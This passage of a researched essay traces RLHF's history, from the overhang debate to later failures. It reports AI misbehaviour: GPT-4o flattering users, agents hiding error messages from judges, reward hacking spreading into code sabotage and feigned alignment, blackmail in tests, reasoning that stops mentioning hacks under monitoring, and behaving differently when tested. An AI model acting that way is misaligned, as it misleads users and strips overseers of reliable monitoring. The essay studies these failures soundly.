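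Christiano expected the public to discover how good language models were by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT, so if he is right, ChatGPT brought the surge of interest forward by about 15 weeks. Powerful AI would then probably arrive less than 15 weeks sooner, because researchers and chip factories would have kept working during those weeks without ChatGPT. The effect would be much larger only if those weeks changed the race in a lasting way, as Habryka feared.

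### Bigger models for the sake of feedback

ChatGPT needed a strong base model for RLHF to work. OpenAI had one partly because safety researchers wanted to train models on human feedback and found the existing models too weak.

In 2024, Anthropic published a conversation among its founders about this period. Amodei, who had led the safety team at OpenAI, said the "whole reason" for scaling up the models was that the earlier ones "weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of". Chris Olah, another founder, said the team also wanted to forecast progress in AI so that people would take the team and its warnings seriously.

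Amodei was already describing the feedback motive in 2019. Ngo quotes Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, in which Amodei tells her that year that OpenAI wants a language model "that humans can give feedback on and interact with", strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. In Mallaby's book, Irving remembers the same period in more practical terms. The team had struggled to get language models to follow instructions, and then decided to "just make the language models stronger". Amodei went on to lead the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 graphics processors.

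Amodei's "whole reason" is still an exaggeration. He told Fortune (2023) that he belonged to a group at OpenAI who believed more strongly than most people there that models would keep improving with more computing power. They also believed that scale alone was not enough. The first belief gave them reason to build larger models whether or not they wanted to train them on feedback. As Ngo understands it, Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China. Ngo credits GPT-1, the start of the series, mainly to Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever. Without RLHF, OpenAI would still have had several other arguments for GPT-3.

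The argument that safety research required work on models like GPT-3 may have mattered more than this suggests, because it convinced people whom the other arguments would not have. Researchers who feared a race with China, or who distrusted faster AI in general, could still work on GPT-3 if they believed it was necessary for safety. The argument fit RLHF particularly well. RLHF's supporters wanted a method that companies could use on their best systems, so they had to test it on similar systems, and they had a reason to build those systems when none existed.

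Christiano's part in this is disputed. Mallaby names Christiano, Amodei and Irving among those who favoured the aggressive scaling that started the race. Ngo reports that Christiano denies supporting the scaling of GPT-2, and understands that Christiano opposed the strategy inside OpenAI. In the exchange with Habryka, Christiano said that the big argument for harm concerned "safety-motivated folk being involved in training language models", and that RLHF itself mattered less.

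He found one argument against his own work most compelling, that safety researchers could have waited for others to build RLHF and spent the time on methods that worked better with small models. He had expected that schemes in which AI systems help human judges would become interesting with Curie, a medium-sized version of GPT-3, but they needed models about 100 times larger. Most of the follow-up to RLHF did not work well on GPT-3 either. On this view, the early work sped up AI a little and produced less benefit than he had hoped.

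No one has a good estimate of how much safety researchers sped up the growth of language models. Hao argues that only OpenAI could have built models on this scale, because of its billionaire backers and Altman's talent for raising money. Ngo thinks she underrates the falling cost of computing, which would soon have let others build large models. One of his readers, who defends much of the safety researchers' record, estimates that the delay would have been at most two to four years if all of them had refused to work for AI companies or advance capabilities. That figure covers everything safety researchers did, including work unrelated to RLHF, but it is many times larger than any of the estimates for ChatGPT.

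Insiders are still revising their accounts of these decisions. Ngo criticised Amodei for publishing OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably language models improve with size and helped convince academics that AGI was plausible. Readers replied that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months, and one said they had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei had opposed publishing it. Ngo then withdrew the criticism.

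### Did early progress make later progress slower?

Christiano also argued that even if RLHF did speed up AI development, avoiding it would have created an overhang, a store of unused potential that may later be released quickly. He thought people would have underestimated AI for longer and invested less. When they discovered their mistake, investment would have risen sharply and capabilities would have jumped. He preferred a world in which training the first AI system able to transform society costs $10 billion to one in which it costs $1 billion, because developers in the cheaper world could increase their spending much faster. He thought these effects would cancel most of the benefit of delay. He made a similar case about AI agents built on language models, comparing the neglected opportunities to dry tinder.

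He also did not like the idea of slowing AI by declining to make it do what people want. He compared this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes would hurt more and the public would oppose new ones.

An invented example shows when the overhang argument holds. Suppose AI reaches a dangerous level of ability in 2030 if safety researchers stay away from language models, and in 2028 if they help to develop them. In 2028 there are fewer AI chips, so fewer copies of AI systems can do research, and getting from dangerous to overwhelming ability takes 12 months instead of 6. By helping, the researchers lose 24 months of preparation but gain 6 months to study dangerous systems before it is too late. This is a good trade if a month of studying dangerous systems is worth more than four months of earlier preparation. Christiano believes that most of the useful safety work will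 happen when such systems exist, so he could accept the trade.

The answer changes if early success also attracts money for chips. If ChatGPT leads investors to fund enough factories that the world has as many chips in 2028 as it would otherwise have had in 2030, the last stage takes 6 months either way and the 24 months are lost.

Ngo thinks something like this happened. Defenders of the overhang argument eventually relied on chip supply as the limit, and he points to how much money has since gone into AI. AI investment accounted for 39% of the growth in US real GDP in the first nine months of 2025, and five technology companies now invest more than the whole world does in oil and natural gas production. One reader replied that chip factories are already working at capacity, so more money cannot quickly produce more chips.

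He also objects to how people used the argument. Anyone who wanted to speed up one ingredient of AI could assume that another would stay scarce. Safety researchers assumed this about algorithms, investment and public understanding in turn, until hardly any limit was left. Ngo's example is Altman, who told him that faster progress in algorithms would reduce the danger of a hardware overhang. Ngo later learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories. Gao says he opposed the overhang argument from the start.

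Ngo also argues that progress compounds, so an early push leads to more progress at every later date. A defender of the overhang argument replied that this misses the point, because the argument concerns how fast AI advances once it reaches a given level of ability, whatever the year, and reaching that level with fewer chips still makes the next step slower. The reply is sound on that narrow question, even if AI systems eventually improve themselves through software alone, since they would still need chips to run on. The defender admitted that impressive early products might increase investment in hardware, which would weaken the argument. Another reader thought the timing had turned out about as badly as possible, with AI likely to begin improving itself just as spending on chips was rising most steeply.

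Sam Marks, who leads the scalable oversight team at Anthropic, defended much of Christiano's reasoning in a long reply to Ngo, but said the arguments about overhang "seem bad or half-baked in retrospect".

Christiano's own forecasts have become more alarming. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported in September that he was joining the board of OpenAI's foundation, which oversees safety at the company. In a statement about the decision, he wrote that AI might fully automate AI research within several months to several years, and that the next six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the almost ten years since the transformer was invented. He put the overall risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over the next three years. These forecasts leave little of the slow, manageable transition that made the overhang argument attractive, though the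 argument could still be right, because the last stage might have been even faster with more chips.

### Replies to Ngo

Marks accepted that safety research had often made AI more commercially valuable and so attracted investment. He thought this was almost unavoidable, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, and fixing them improves the product. He said he would have made most of the choices Christiano made, and that he would rethink his career if Ngo could show that those choices had done more harm than good. To be convinced, he wanted Ngo to weigh the benefits as carefully as the harms.

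He said things could be worse in several ways. Today's AI systems could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't. They write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor, and they can help with safety research. He partly credited the decision to build AI from language models. Researchers at DeepMind had similarly argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than reinforcement learning in virtual worlds. Ngo doubts their sincerity, since people who feared reinforcement learning should have hesitated before applying it to language models. But they could consistently have done both if a little reinforcement learning on a model of human text is safer than training an agent from scratch, which is roughly what Marks believes.

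Marks also defended doing RLHF before anything more ambitious. If researchers had started with debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and it had worked, they would not have known whether the debate had helped or whether any training on human labels would have done as well.

Ngo replied that he could not do the weighing Marks asked for, and doubted that anyone could do it reliably. He isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. He objects that safety researchers made decisions by comparing imaginary futures, which is easily biased towards whatever brings money and prestige, and that they rarely criticised one another for it. He regards Christiano's 2023 account as a defence of past work, and notes that the original version did not mention ChatGPT. Another reader objected that to show people were fooling themselves, Ngo would first have to show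 that their arguments were bad, which requires estimating costs and benefits.

A reader pointed out to Ngo that Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist about Christiano's approach, had praised the 2020 paper on summaries when it came out. Yudkowsky later explained that he had liked how the paper predicted that the method would break down under too much optimisation and then measured how much it could take. Ngo said this moved him somewhat towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

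Irving has not published a full account of his own decisions. The closest Ngo could find is Irving's post about leaving DeepMind for the British government's AI Security Institute. Irving wrote there that technical safety work inside AI companies both improves safety and speeds up progress. He thought the arguments for doing it anyway were often correct, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

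Some researchers held ideas back. Ngo says a researcher known as Janus discovered that language models do better when they reason step by step in writing, more than a year before this became common, and kept fairly quiet about it. Gao pressed EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, to do the same. He now says it is unclear whether this delayed anything, and he is not sure he would do it again.

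## 2022 to 2026: where RLHF-trained models fail

Few companies still train a chatbot by RLHF alone. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI begins with supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people or by existing models, then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, adherence to the company's written rules, and whether users like the answers. When a model trained this way misbehaves, it is hard to tell which part of the training was responsible, and few failures of current models are clearly due to RLHF alone.

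Some faults come from the method itself. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) calls a fault tractable if better practice could fix it within RLHF, and fundamental if fixing it would require a method that is no longer RLHF. Labellers who are careless, biased or unrepresentative of the public are a tractable problem, while people's inability to evaluate difficult tasks, even with full information and plenty of time, is fundamental. The survey cites an experiment in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, despite having no time limit.

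Casper and colleagues admit that the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems is not sharp. They count careless mistakes as tractable even though nobody can eliminate them entirely, so a tractable problem may become rare and still rule out a worst-case guarantee. They also note that RLHF had not made models robust to deliberate attacks on their safeguards.

### How overoptimisation grows

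In 2020, OpenAI's team trained a policy too hard against a fixed reward model, and its summaries got worse. Researchers needed many precise measurements of quality to predict when this would happen, but human labels were too expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a reward model in place of human labelers.

The researchers treated the score from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true quality of an answer and called it the gold score. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, kept a tenth for testing, and trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

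Optimising with either ordinary reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling kept raising the proxy score, but the gold score rose at first and later fell. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged and instead generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, and let R be the gain in gold score. The curves that fitted best were

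best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

The values of α and β depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Roughly, α describes the initial improvement and β how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Beyond those zero points, the answers are worse than before training, and the values given by both formulas keep falling without limit.

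Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has a known defect very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinite slope.

Larger reward models helped. In the reinforcement learning runs, α stayed about the same across reward model sizes, while β fell smoothly as size increased. If α is 1 and a larger reward model lowers β from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves from a distance of 2.7 to 4.5, and the best achievable gain rises from 1.36 to 1.79. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

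A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a higher level, but both peaked at almost the same distance. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that a bigger model does not automatically exploit a given reward model more, although the comparison covered only two sizes.

The KL penalty, which developers had relied on since 2019, had the same effect as stopping training earlier. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

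Random error in the reward model cannot easily explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both the gold score and the noise follow bell curves. Then the expected gold score rises by a fixed share of any rise in the proxy score, equal to the variance of the gold score divided by the sum of the gold score and noise variances. If the two variances are equal, the expected gold score still rises by half as much as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues think the decline happens mainly because the policy moves away from the kinds of answers the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy then writes answers far longer than anyone wants.

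The usual remedy is to collect fresh labels, as was done for the Pong agents in 2017. Gao and colleagues calculated, but did not test, the benefit of dividing the total distance into k rounds with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay constant and the distances add up, the final gold score would rise by β × d × log k. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from ten to twenty.

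Overoptimization persists without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train the policy directly on people's comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization formula from reinforcement learning also fits these methods well, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) criticises earlier work for taking the reward model as given, without asking how far a policy can safely move on a certain amount of preference data. Accurate scaling laws for that relationship are still a goal.

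These curves help a developer decide when to stop training, but they are averages over many prompts. A policy whose training stops at the peak may still give terrible answers to some of them. The experiment also assumes that the labels are right, so Gao and colleagues place the 2017 robot hand, where the labels were wrong, outside their setting. They expect that the trends might not hold at all for a policy that can deliberately manipulate its reward model.

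### The sycophantic update to ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A small shift in weights can change which answer gets the higher reward. Suppose, as an invented example, that a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main signal and 3 points higher on user feedback. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and user feedback 0.2, the honest answer scores 0.2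 points higher overall. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. The user trial tracked ratings, preferences and patterns of use, so it largely measured the kind of approval that the new reward signal was encouraging. OpenAI's summarisation team had much the same problem in 2019, when similar labellers supplied both the training data and the evaluation.

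OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should act, already had a section against sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that OpenAI had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

OpenAI corrected the model quickly. It changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on the Monday, which took about a day. This is roughly how Christiano expected oversight to work when stakes are low. But restoring the old model could not reverse any impulsive decision someone had already made on the new one's advice, and OpenAI listed mental health among its concerns.

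OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over bad behaviour even when the metrics look good. Both changes should make a repeat less likely, but the underlying incentive is harder to remove. Casper and colleagues list the fact that judges can be misled as one of RLHF's fundamental problems, because a policy can gain from any difference between what people approve of and what is good for them. They add that language models can be sycophantic before any RLHF, and that it is unclear how much RLHF contributes.

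### Judges who see only part of the work

When an AI agent installs software or searches the web, much of its work happens out of sight. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF does if people judge such work after seeing only part of it.

Let G be the true value of everything that happened. The judge sees only part of it, forms a belief about the rest, and rates the work by its expected value under that belief. Call this rating G_obs. Lang and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF, even with unlimited comparisons, favours the policy with the highest average G_obs, whatever its average G. (The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the judge.)

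Their main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. If the log shows no errors, the user can't tell whether the assistant left the computer alone or hid a failed installation. Suppose leaving the computer alone is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because it is harder to repair. A user who sees a clean log and thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure rates the work at −0.6. A visible error gets −5, so training teaches the assistant to hide errors. With these numbers, hiding errors earns a higher rating unless the user thinks a clean log is at least 83% likely to conceal a failure.

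The general result follows from a short calculation. Let J be a policy's average true value and J_obs its average rating. The difference J_obs − J is the amount by which the judge overestimates the work on average, minus the amount by which the judge underestimates it. Now let A be the truly best policy and B the policy that RLHF favours, and suppose B is worse than A. Then J_obs(B) is at least J_obs(A), because B has the highest possible rating, while J(B) is less than J(A). It follows that

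J_obs(B) − J(B) > J_obs(A) − J(A)

Compared with A, therefore, B must cause more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call the extra overestimation "deceptive inflation", and hiding errors is an example. They call it "overjustification" when a policy does worse work to avoid being underrated, such as when an assistant fills its log with needless detail to prove it is busy. Neither requires the policy to intend to deceive.

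The proof assumes that the judge's choices follow the standard formula for noisy but rational comparisons, but real people also make systematic mistakes. The discrepancy would vanish if the judge knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned about it perfectly, which Lang and colleagues consider unrealistic.

Casper and colleagues had classed the judges' incomplete view as a tractable problem, presumably because developers can often show them more. The later result makes this look optimistic for agents whose logs run to thousands of lines, which nobody has time to read in full. Developers could instead correct for what the judge believes, and in small experiments this improved the policy. But in some realistic cases the feedback fits several accounts of what the person values, and more feedback of the same kind cannot rule out the wrong ones. An agent trained on a wrong account could do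 arbitrarily badly.

### Good behaviour in chat that does not reach agents

RLHF can also succeed on the prompts used in training but leave behaviour elsewhere unchanged. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) reports an experiment on this. "Reward hacking" means getting a high reward without doing the task as intended.

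The researchers took a pretrained model and told it about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through extra training documents or in its prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers used it as a coding agent on their own project, it tried to sabotage the code.

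The researchers then applied RLHF with ordinary chat prompts. The model behaved well in tests that resembled chats but remained misaligned in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools and acts over many steps, so a developer who tested it only in chats would have missed the problem.

RLHF did not cause the misbehaviour here, but it only partly corrected it. Using a more varied set of prompts made RLHF effective. Preventing the cheating in the first place also worked. A third remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to wider misalignment.

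Anthropic found a similar gap in its released Claude 4 models, which had sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests with fictional scenarios. In May 2026 it described three possible explanations: its training on good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded such actions, another part of training might have had a bad side effect, or the safety training might not have covered situations like these. The company now thinks the last explanation is largely right. When it trained Claude 4, nearly all of its data for teaching the model to be helpful, honest and harmless was standard RLHF data from chats, with no examples of agents using tools.

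Other researchers have found the same divide between words and actions. In *Mind the GAP* (2026), models refused harmful requests in their written replies while carrying them out through tool calls, the commands by which a model operates other software. Prompts that stressed safety produced more written refusals, but in one comparison of prompts they did not significantly change the safety of the tool calls in any of six models. The paper hypothesizes that writing a reply and choosing a tool call are partly separate processes, and that training one therefore does not fully train the other.

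More training on more tasks may not be enough either. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compared models that imitated a safe teacher with models that imitated one who ignored safety. Both teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe teacher was considerably harder to imitate on new ones. The paper's explanation is that what counts as safe depends on the task in a complicated way, so a model can learn what a new task requires without learning how to do it safely. These models learned by imitation, with no reward model, so a developer who replaced RLHF with careful demonstrations would probably face the same problem.

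### Training that made a model keep quiet about cheating

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. In 2026 Google reported what can happen when training directly rewards or penalises that reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes an analysis of an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that indicate reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

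If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, with silent hacks rising from 11 to 46 and openly discussed ones falling only from 89 to 80. Someone monitoring the vocabulary would have seen a large improvement while the model was cheating more and hiding about four times as many hacks.

In a comparable Google run, the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, and the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the silence in the other run. The two runs may not have involved human judges, but RLHF would create the same pressure if people read a model's reasoning and penalized the admissions they found there.

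Developers can also apply this pressure by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticises Anthropic for doing so. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning.) After such training, the company and outsiders may miss misbehaviour, or see it and wrongly conclude that it was unintentional. Redwood Research adds that Anthropic currently relies little on reading its models' reasoning when it assesses their risks, which limits the damage.

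### Lower failure rates

Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of trials in some test scenarios. According to Anthropic's post *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail on the same evaluation. Anthropic trained the models on quite different situations, where a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or evading oversight, so the models are unlikely to have merely memorised the right answers. The company also reports continued improvement in other behaviours on its automated alignment assessment.

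A perfect score is not a worst-case guarantee, because it covers only the scenarios that somebody thought to test. After the blackmail results improved, researchers looked for failures in a wider range of simulated jobs and reported the results in a follow-up on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. They wrote simulated deployments in which an agent's mistakes could do harm, and ran models through them with Petri, an open-source auditing tool. They found kinds of concerning behaviour that the older tests had not covered.

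Models may also behave differently on inputs they classify as likely tests. The estimates of rare failures discussed earlier assumed that test inputs resemble real ones. That assumption fails if a model can tell the two apart, even when developers have copied real conditions almost perfectly.

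## 2018 to 2026: the harder schemes compared with RLHF

In 2018 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind proposed three ways to train AI systems on work that people cannot judge unaided: iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling. All three are forms of scalable oversight, which helps people judge such work, usually with AI. Safety researchers later described RLHF as both the foundation for these schemes and the baseline for judging them. Few of the main trials used it as a baseline by training one model on plain human feedback and another with help for the judges, spending about the same on each, and comparing the results.

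### How the three schemes work

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines their answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, which makes it a better assistant for the next round. The model's answers are random at first, so it begins by learning to answer questions the person can answer alone, then progressively harder ones.

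Asking a person at every step would take too much human time, so a second model learns to predict which subquestions the person asks and how they combine the answers. RLHF's reward model also saves human time, but it predicts people's preferences rather than how they work. Christiano and colleagues tested a version that learned by imitation. For many important uses, they expected to learn a reward function from the person and the assistants together, then train against it as in RLHF.

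The amplification experiment used five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. A hand-written algorithm split up the questions in place of a person. Amplification learned almost as fast as supervised learning on the correct answers, although it needed about twice as much computing per question. It used tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas supervised learning needed tens of millions of answers. The researchers acknowledged that the experiment did not test whether people can split up real tasks.

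In debate, two AI systems argue for their answers in front of a human judge, and each is trained to win. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose one system, Alice, says how many primes there are below a million and how many are below half a million. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and the other system, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check some sums and whether that number is prime.

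Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". It uses RLHF's learned predictor of human judgments, which would decide most debates during training. In the first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debating programs chose the pixels. No people judged these debates, so the result could not show whether debate improves on human feedback.

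Recursive reward modelling reuses all of RLHF. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) suggests training a first agent with ordinary human feedback on a narrow task, then using it to help people judge a second agent on a harder one. For example, someone training an agent to write fantasy novels could use other agents to summarise the plot and check how the characters develop. Leike and colleagues did not know whether one agent's mistakes would grow in the next.

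They also required the method to be "economical", meaning that it should cost no more and perform no worse than other training methods. Irving and colleagues likewise wanted debate to be competitive with unsafe alternatives. By their own standards, a scheme that produces better answers still falls short if the judging costs far more.

### Books in pieces

In the first large trial on a realistic task, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels averaging over 100,000 words (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, 2021). GPT-3 could read only a page or two at a time, so a program cut each book into pieces. The model summarised each piece, then summarised groups of summaries until only one was left. Labellers compared summaries of one piece or group at a time, so they never had to read the whole book.

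For the final test, two labellers read each of 40 popular books published in 2020 and rated the models' summaries from 1 to 7. The best model scored 6 on just over 5% of its summaries and 5 on just over 15%, but its average was well below that of human writers. At 175 billion parameters, RLHF clearly beat supervised fine-tuning.

Both of those models worked on books in pieces, so the comparison measures the benefit of RLHF and not the benefit of splitting up the task. Nobody trained a model with plain RLHF on whole books. Such a model would have had to process far more text at once, and each label would have cost over 50 times as much because the judge would have had to read the whole book. A budget that buys 10,000 judgments of pieces would buy fewer than 200 judgments of books. Gao and colleagues later found, on other tasks, that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons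 did little better than chance, so splitting would probably have done much better than plain RLHF on the same budget.

Summarizing a book in pieces can also introduce errors. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model, which saw only that passage, reported a marriage proposal. Errors also accumulated from one level to the next, which partly answers the question Leike and colleagues left open. Whole-book summaries scored lower than those at any single step, and further training on the upper levels did not help.

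Wu and colleagues compared RLHF with training on the same number of labels made up entirely of written examples, a test that OpenAI's earlier summarisation team could not afford. The same labellers wrote example summaries of short passages and compared the model's summaries. A model trained on 10,000 examples and 10,000 comparisons clearly beat one trained on 20,000 examples alone. Making a comparison took a third as long as writing an example, so RLHF also needed about a third less labelling time. When both methods had half as much data, they performed about equally well, and RLHF still saved a third of the time. This is good evidence that RLHF deserved to be the baseline, at least for summaries and leaving aside the cost of computing.

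### Critics for summaries and code

A simpler way to help a judge is to have a model point out flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a model to criticise summaries by imitating human critics, without reinforcement learning. Labellers then looked for flaws in summaries, either with eight suggestions from the model or without any.

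Labellers who saw the model's suggestions found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted to mislead readers. Labellers found it 45% of the time with suggestions and 27% without. The writers judged about the same share of criticisms valid in both groups (71% and 73%), so the labellers were not just accepting whatever the model suggested.

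Assisted judging therefore beat unassisted judging at equal labelling time. But RLHF needs people to say which of two answers is better, and finding more flaws does not necessarily make those choices more accurate. Saunders and colleagues had first tried a task based on comparisons and found it harder to work with. They wanted to learn how useful critiques would be for training without running the training, so they trained no model on assisted judgments that could be compared with one trained with plain RLHF.

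They did make one comparison using about equal compute, to test whether critiques help a model improve its own answers. Generating several revisions without critiques and keeping the best one seemed to work better than revising in response to a critique. They also found no clear sign that larger models were getting better at explaining all the flaws they could detect. This matters for oversight because a judge can't act on a flaw that the critic detects but doesn't explain.

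Two years later OpenAI applied the idea to code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train the critic itself, called CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, described them, and then rated critiques by whether they caught the bugs. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. On mistakes ChatGPT had made on its own, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

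The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than contractors alone, and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model alone. McAleese and colleagues estimated that without the special training, a model would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many bugs.

These figures compare reviews of code. Leike described a test closer to what RLHF needs in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2024 talk about his time at OpenAI. People had to judge a program's correctness without running it, and some had a critic's help. Those with help were more accurate on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'" and hoped that a stronger critic would make the effect clearer.

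### Judging after the outcome

The clearest win over RLHF comes from helping judges in a different way, by showing them what happens next. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots that advise people on what to buy. A shopper who wants a television with 8K resolution may give the chatbot a high rating for saying that a certain model has it, before discovering that it doesn't. In RLHS, a language model simulates the purchase and its outcome before the judge rates the conversation.

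This would help little if the chatbot could also fool the simulation, so the simulator uses the facts about the product and ignores the chatbot's claims. The simulation may still be wrong, but the chatbot cannot raise its reward by making it more optimistic. Christiano had warned that waiting for results gives an AI system more room to manipulate the measures of success, and this design removes one way to do that.

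In the main experiments, the ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings rose as its advice got worse. The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with a chatbot trained either on immediate ratings or on ratings given after a simulated outcome. The researchers scored each decision from −1 to 1. Buying something unsuitable scored −1 and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $500 when a suitable item was available for $400 scored 0.8.

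| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers' rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Shoppers' rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An evaluation of only the first row would have found no advantage. On average, shoppers who used the first chatbot did worse than if they had bought nothing.

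Both chatbots learned from the same kind of judge, so the comparison is fairly even apart from the computing needed for the simulations. But the judge in training was a 70-billion-parameter language model standing in for people, and the two chatbots in the shopping study learned directly from its choices, without a separate reward model. The result is good evidence that training works better when the judge sees outcomes, but it does not show how much human judges would gain from seeing them. The task was also unusually easy to simulate, since a product either had the feature or didn't. Liang and colleagues say that longer chains of cause and effect will need simulations that adapt to the situation.

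None of these trials produced a comparable result for debate, though its theory has advanced. The 2018 analysis assumed that an honest debater could carry out computation that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, found rules under which the honest debater needs far less computation, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more.

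Human weaknesses are harder to remove with better rules. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) varies the style of argument in debates while keeping the speakers' evidence and conclusions fixed. If style alone can change a verdict, a debater can win without the better evidence.

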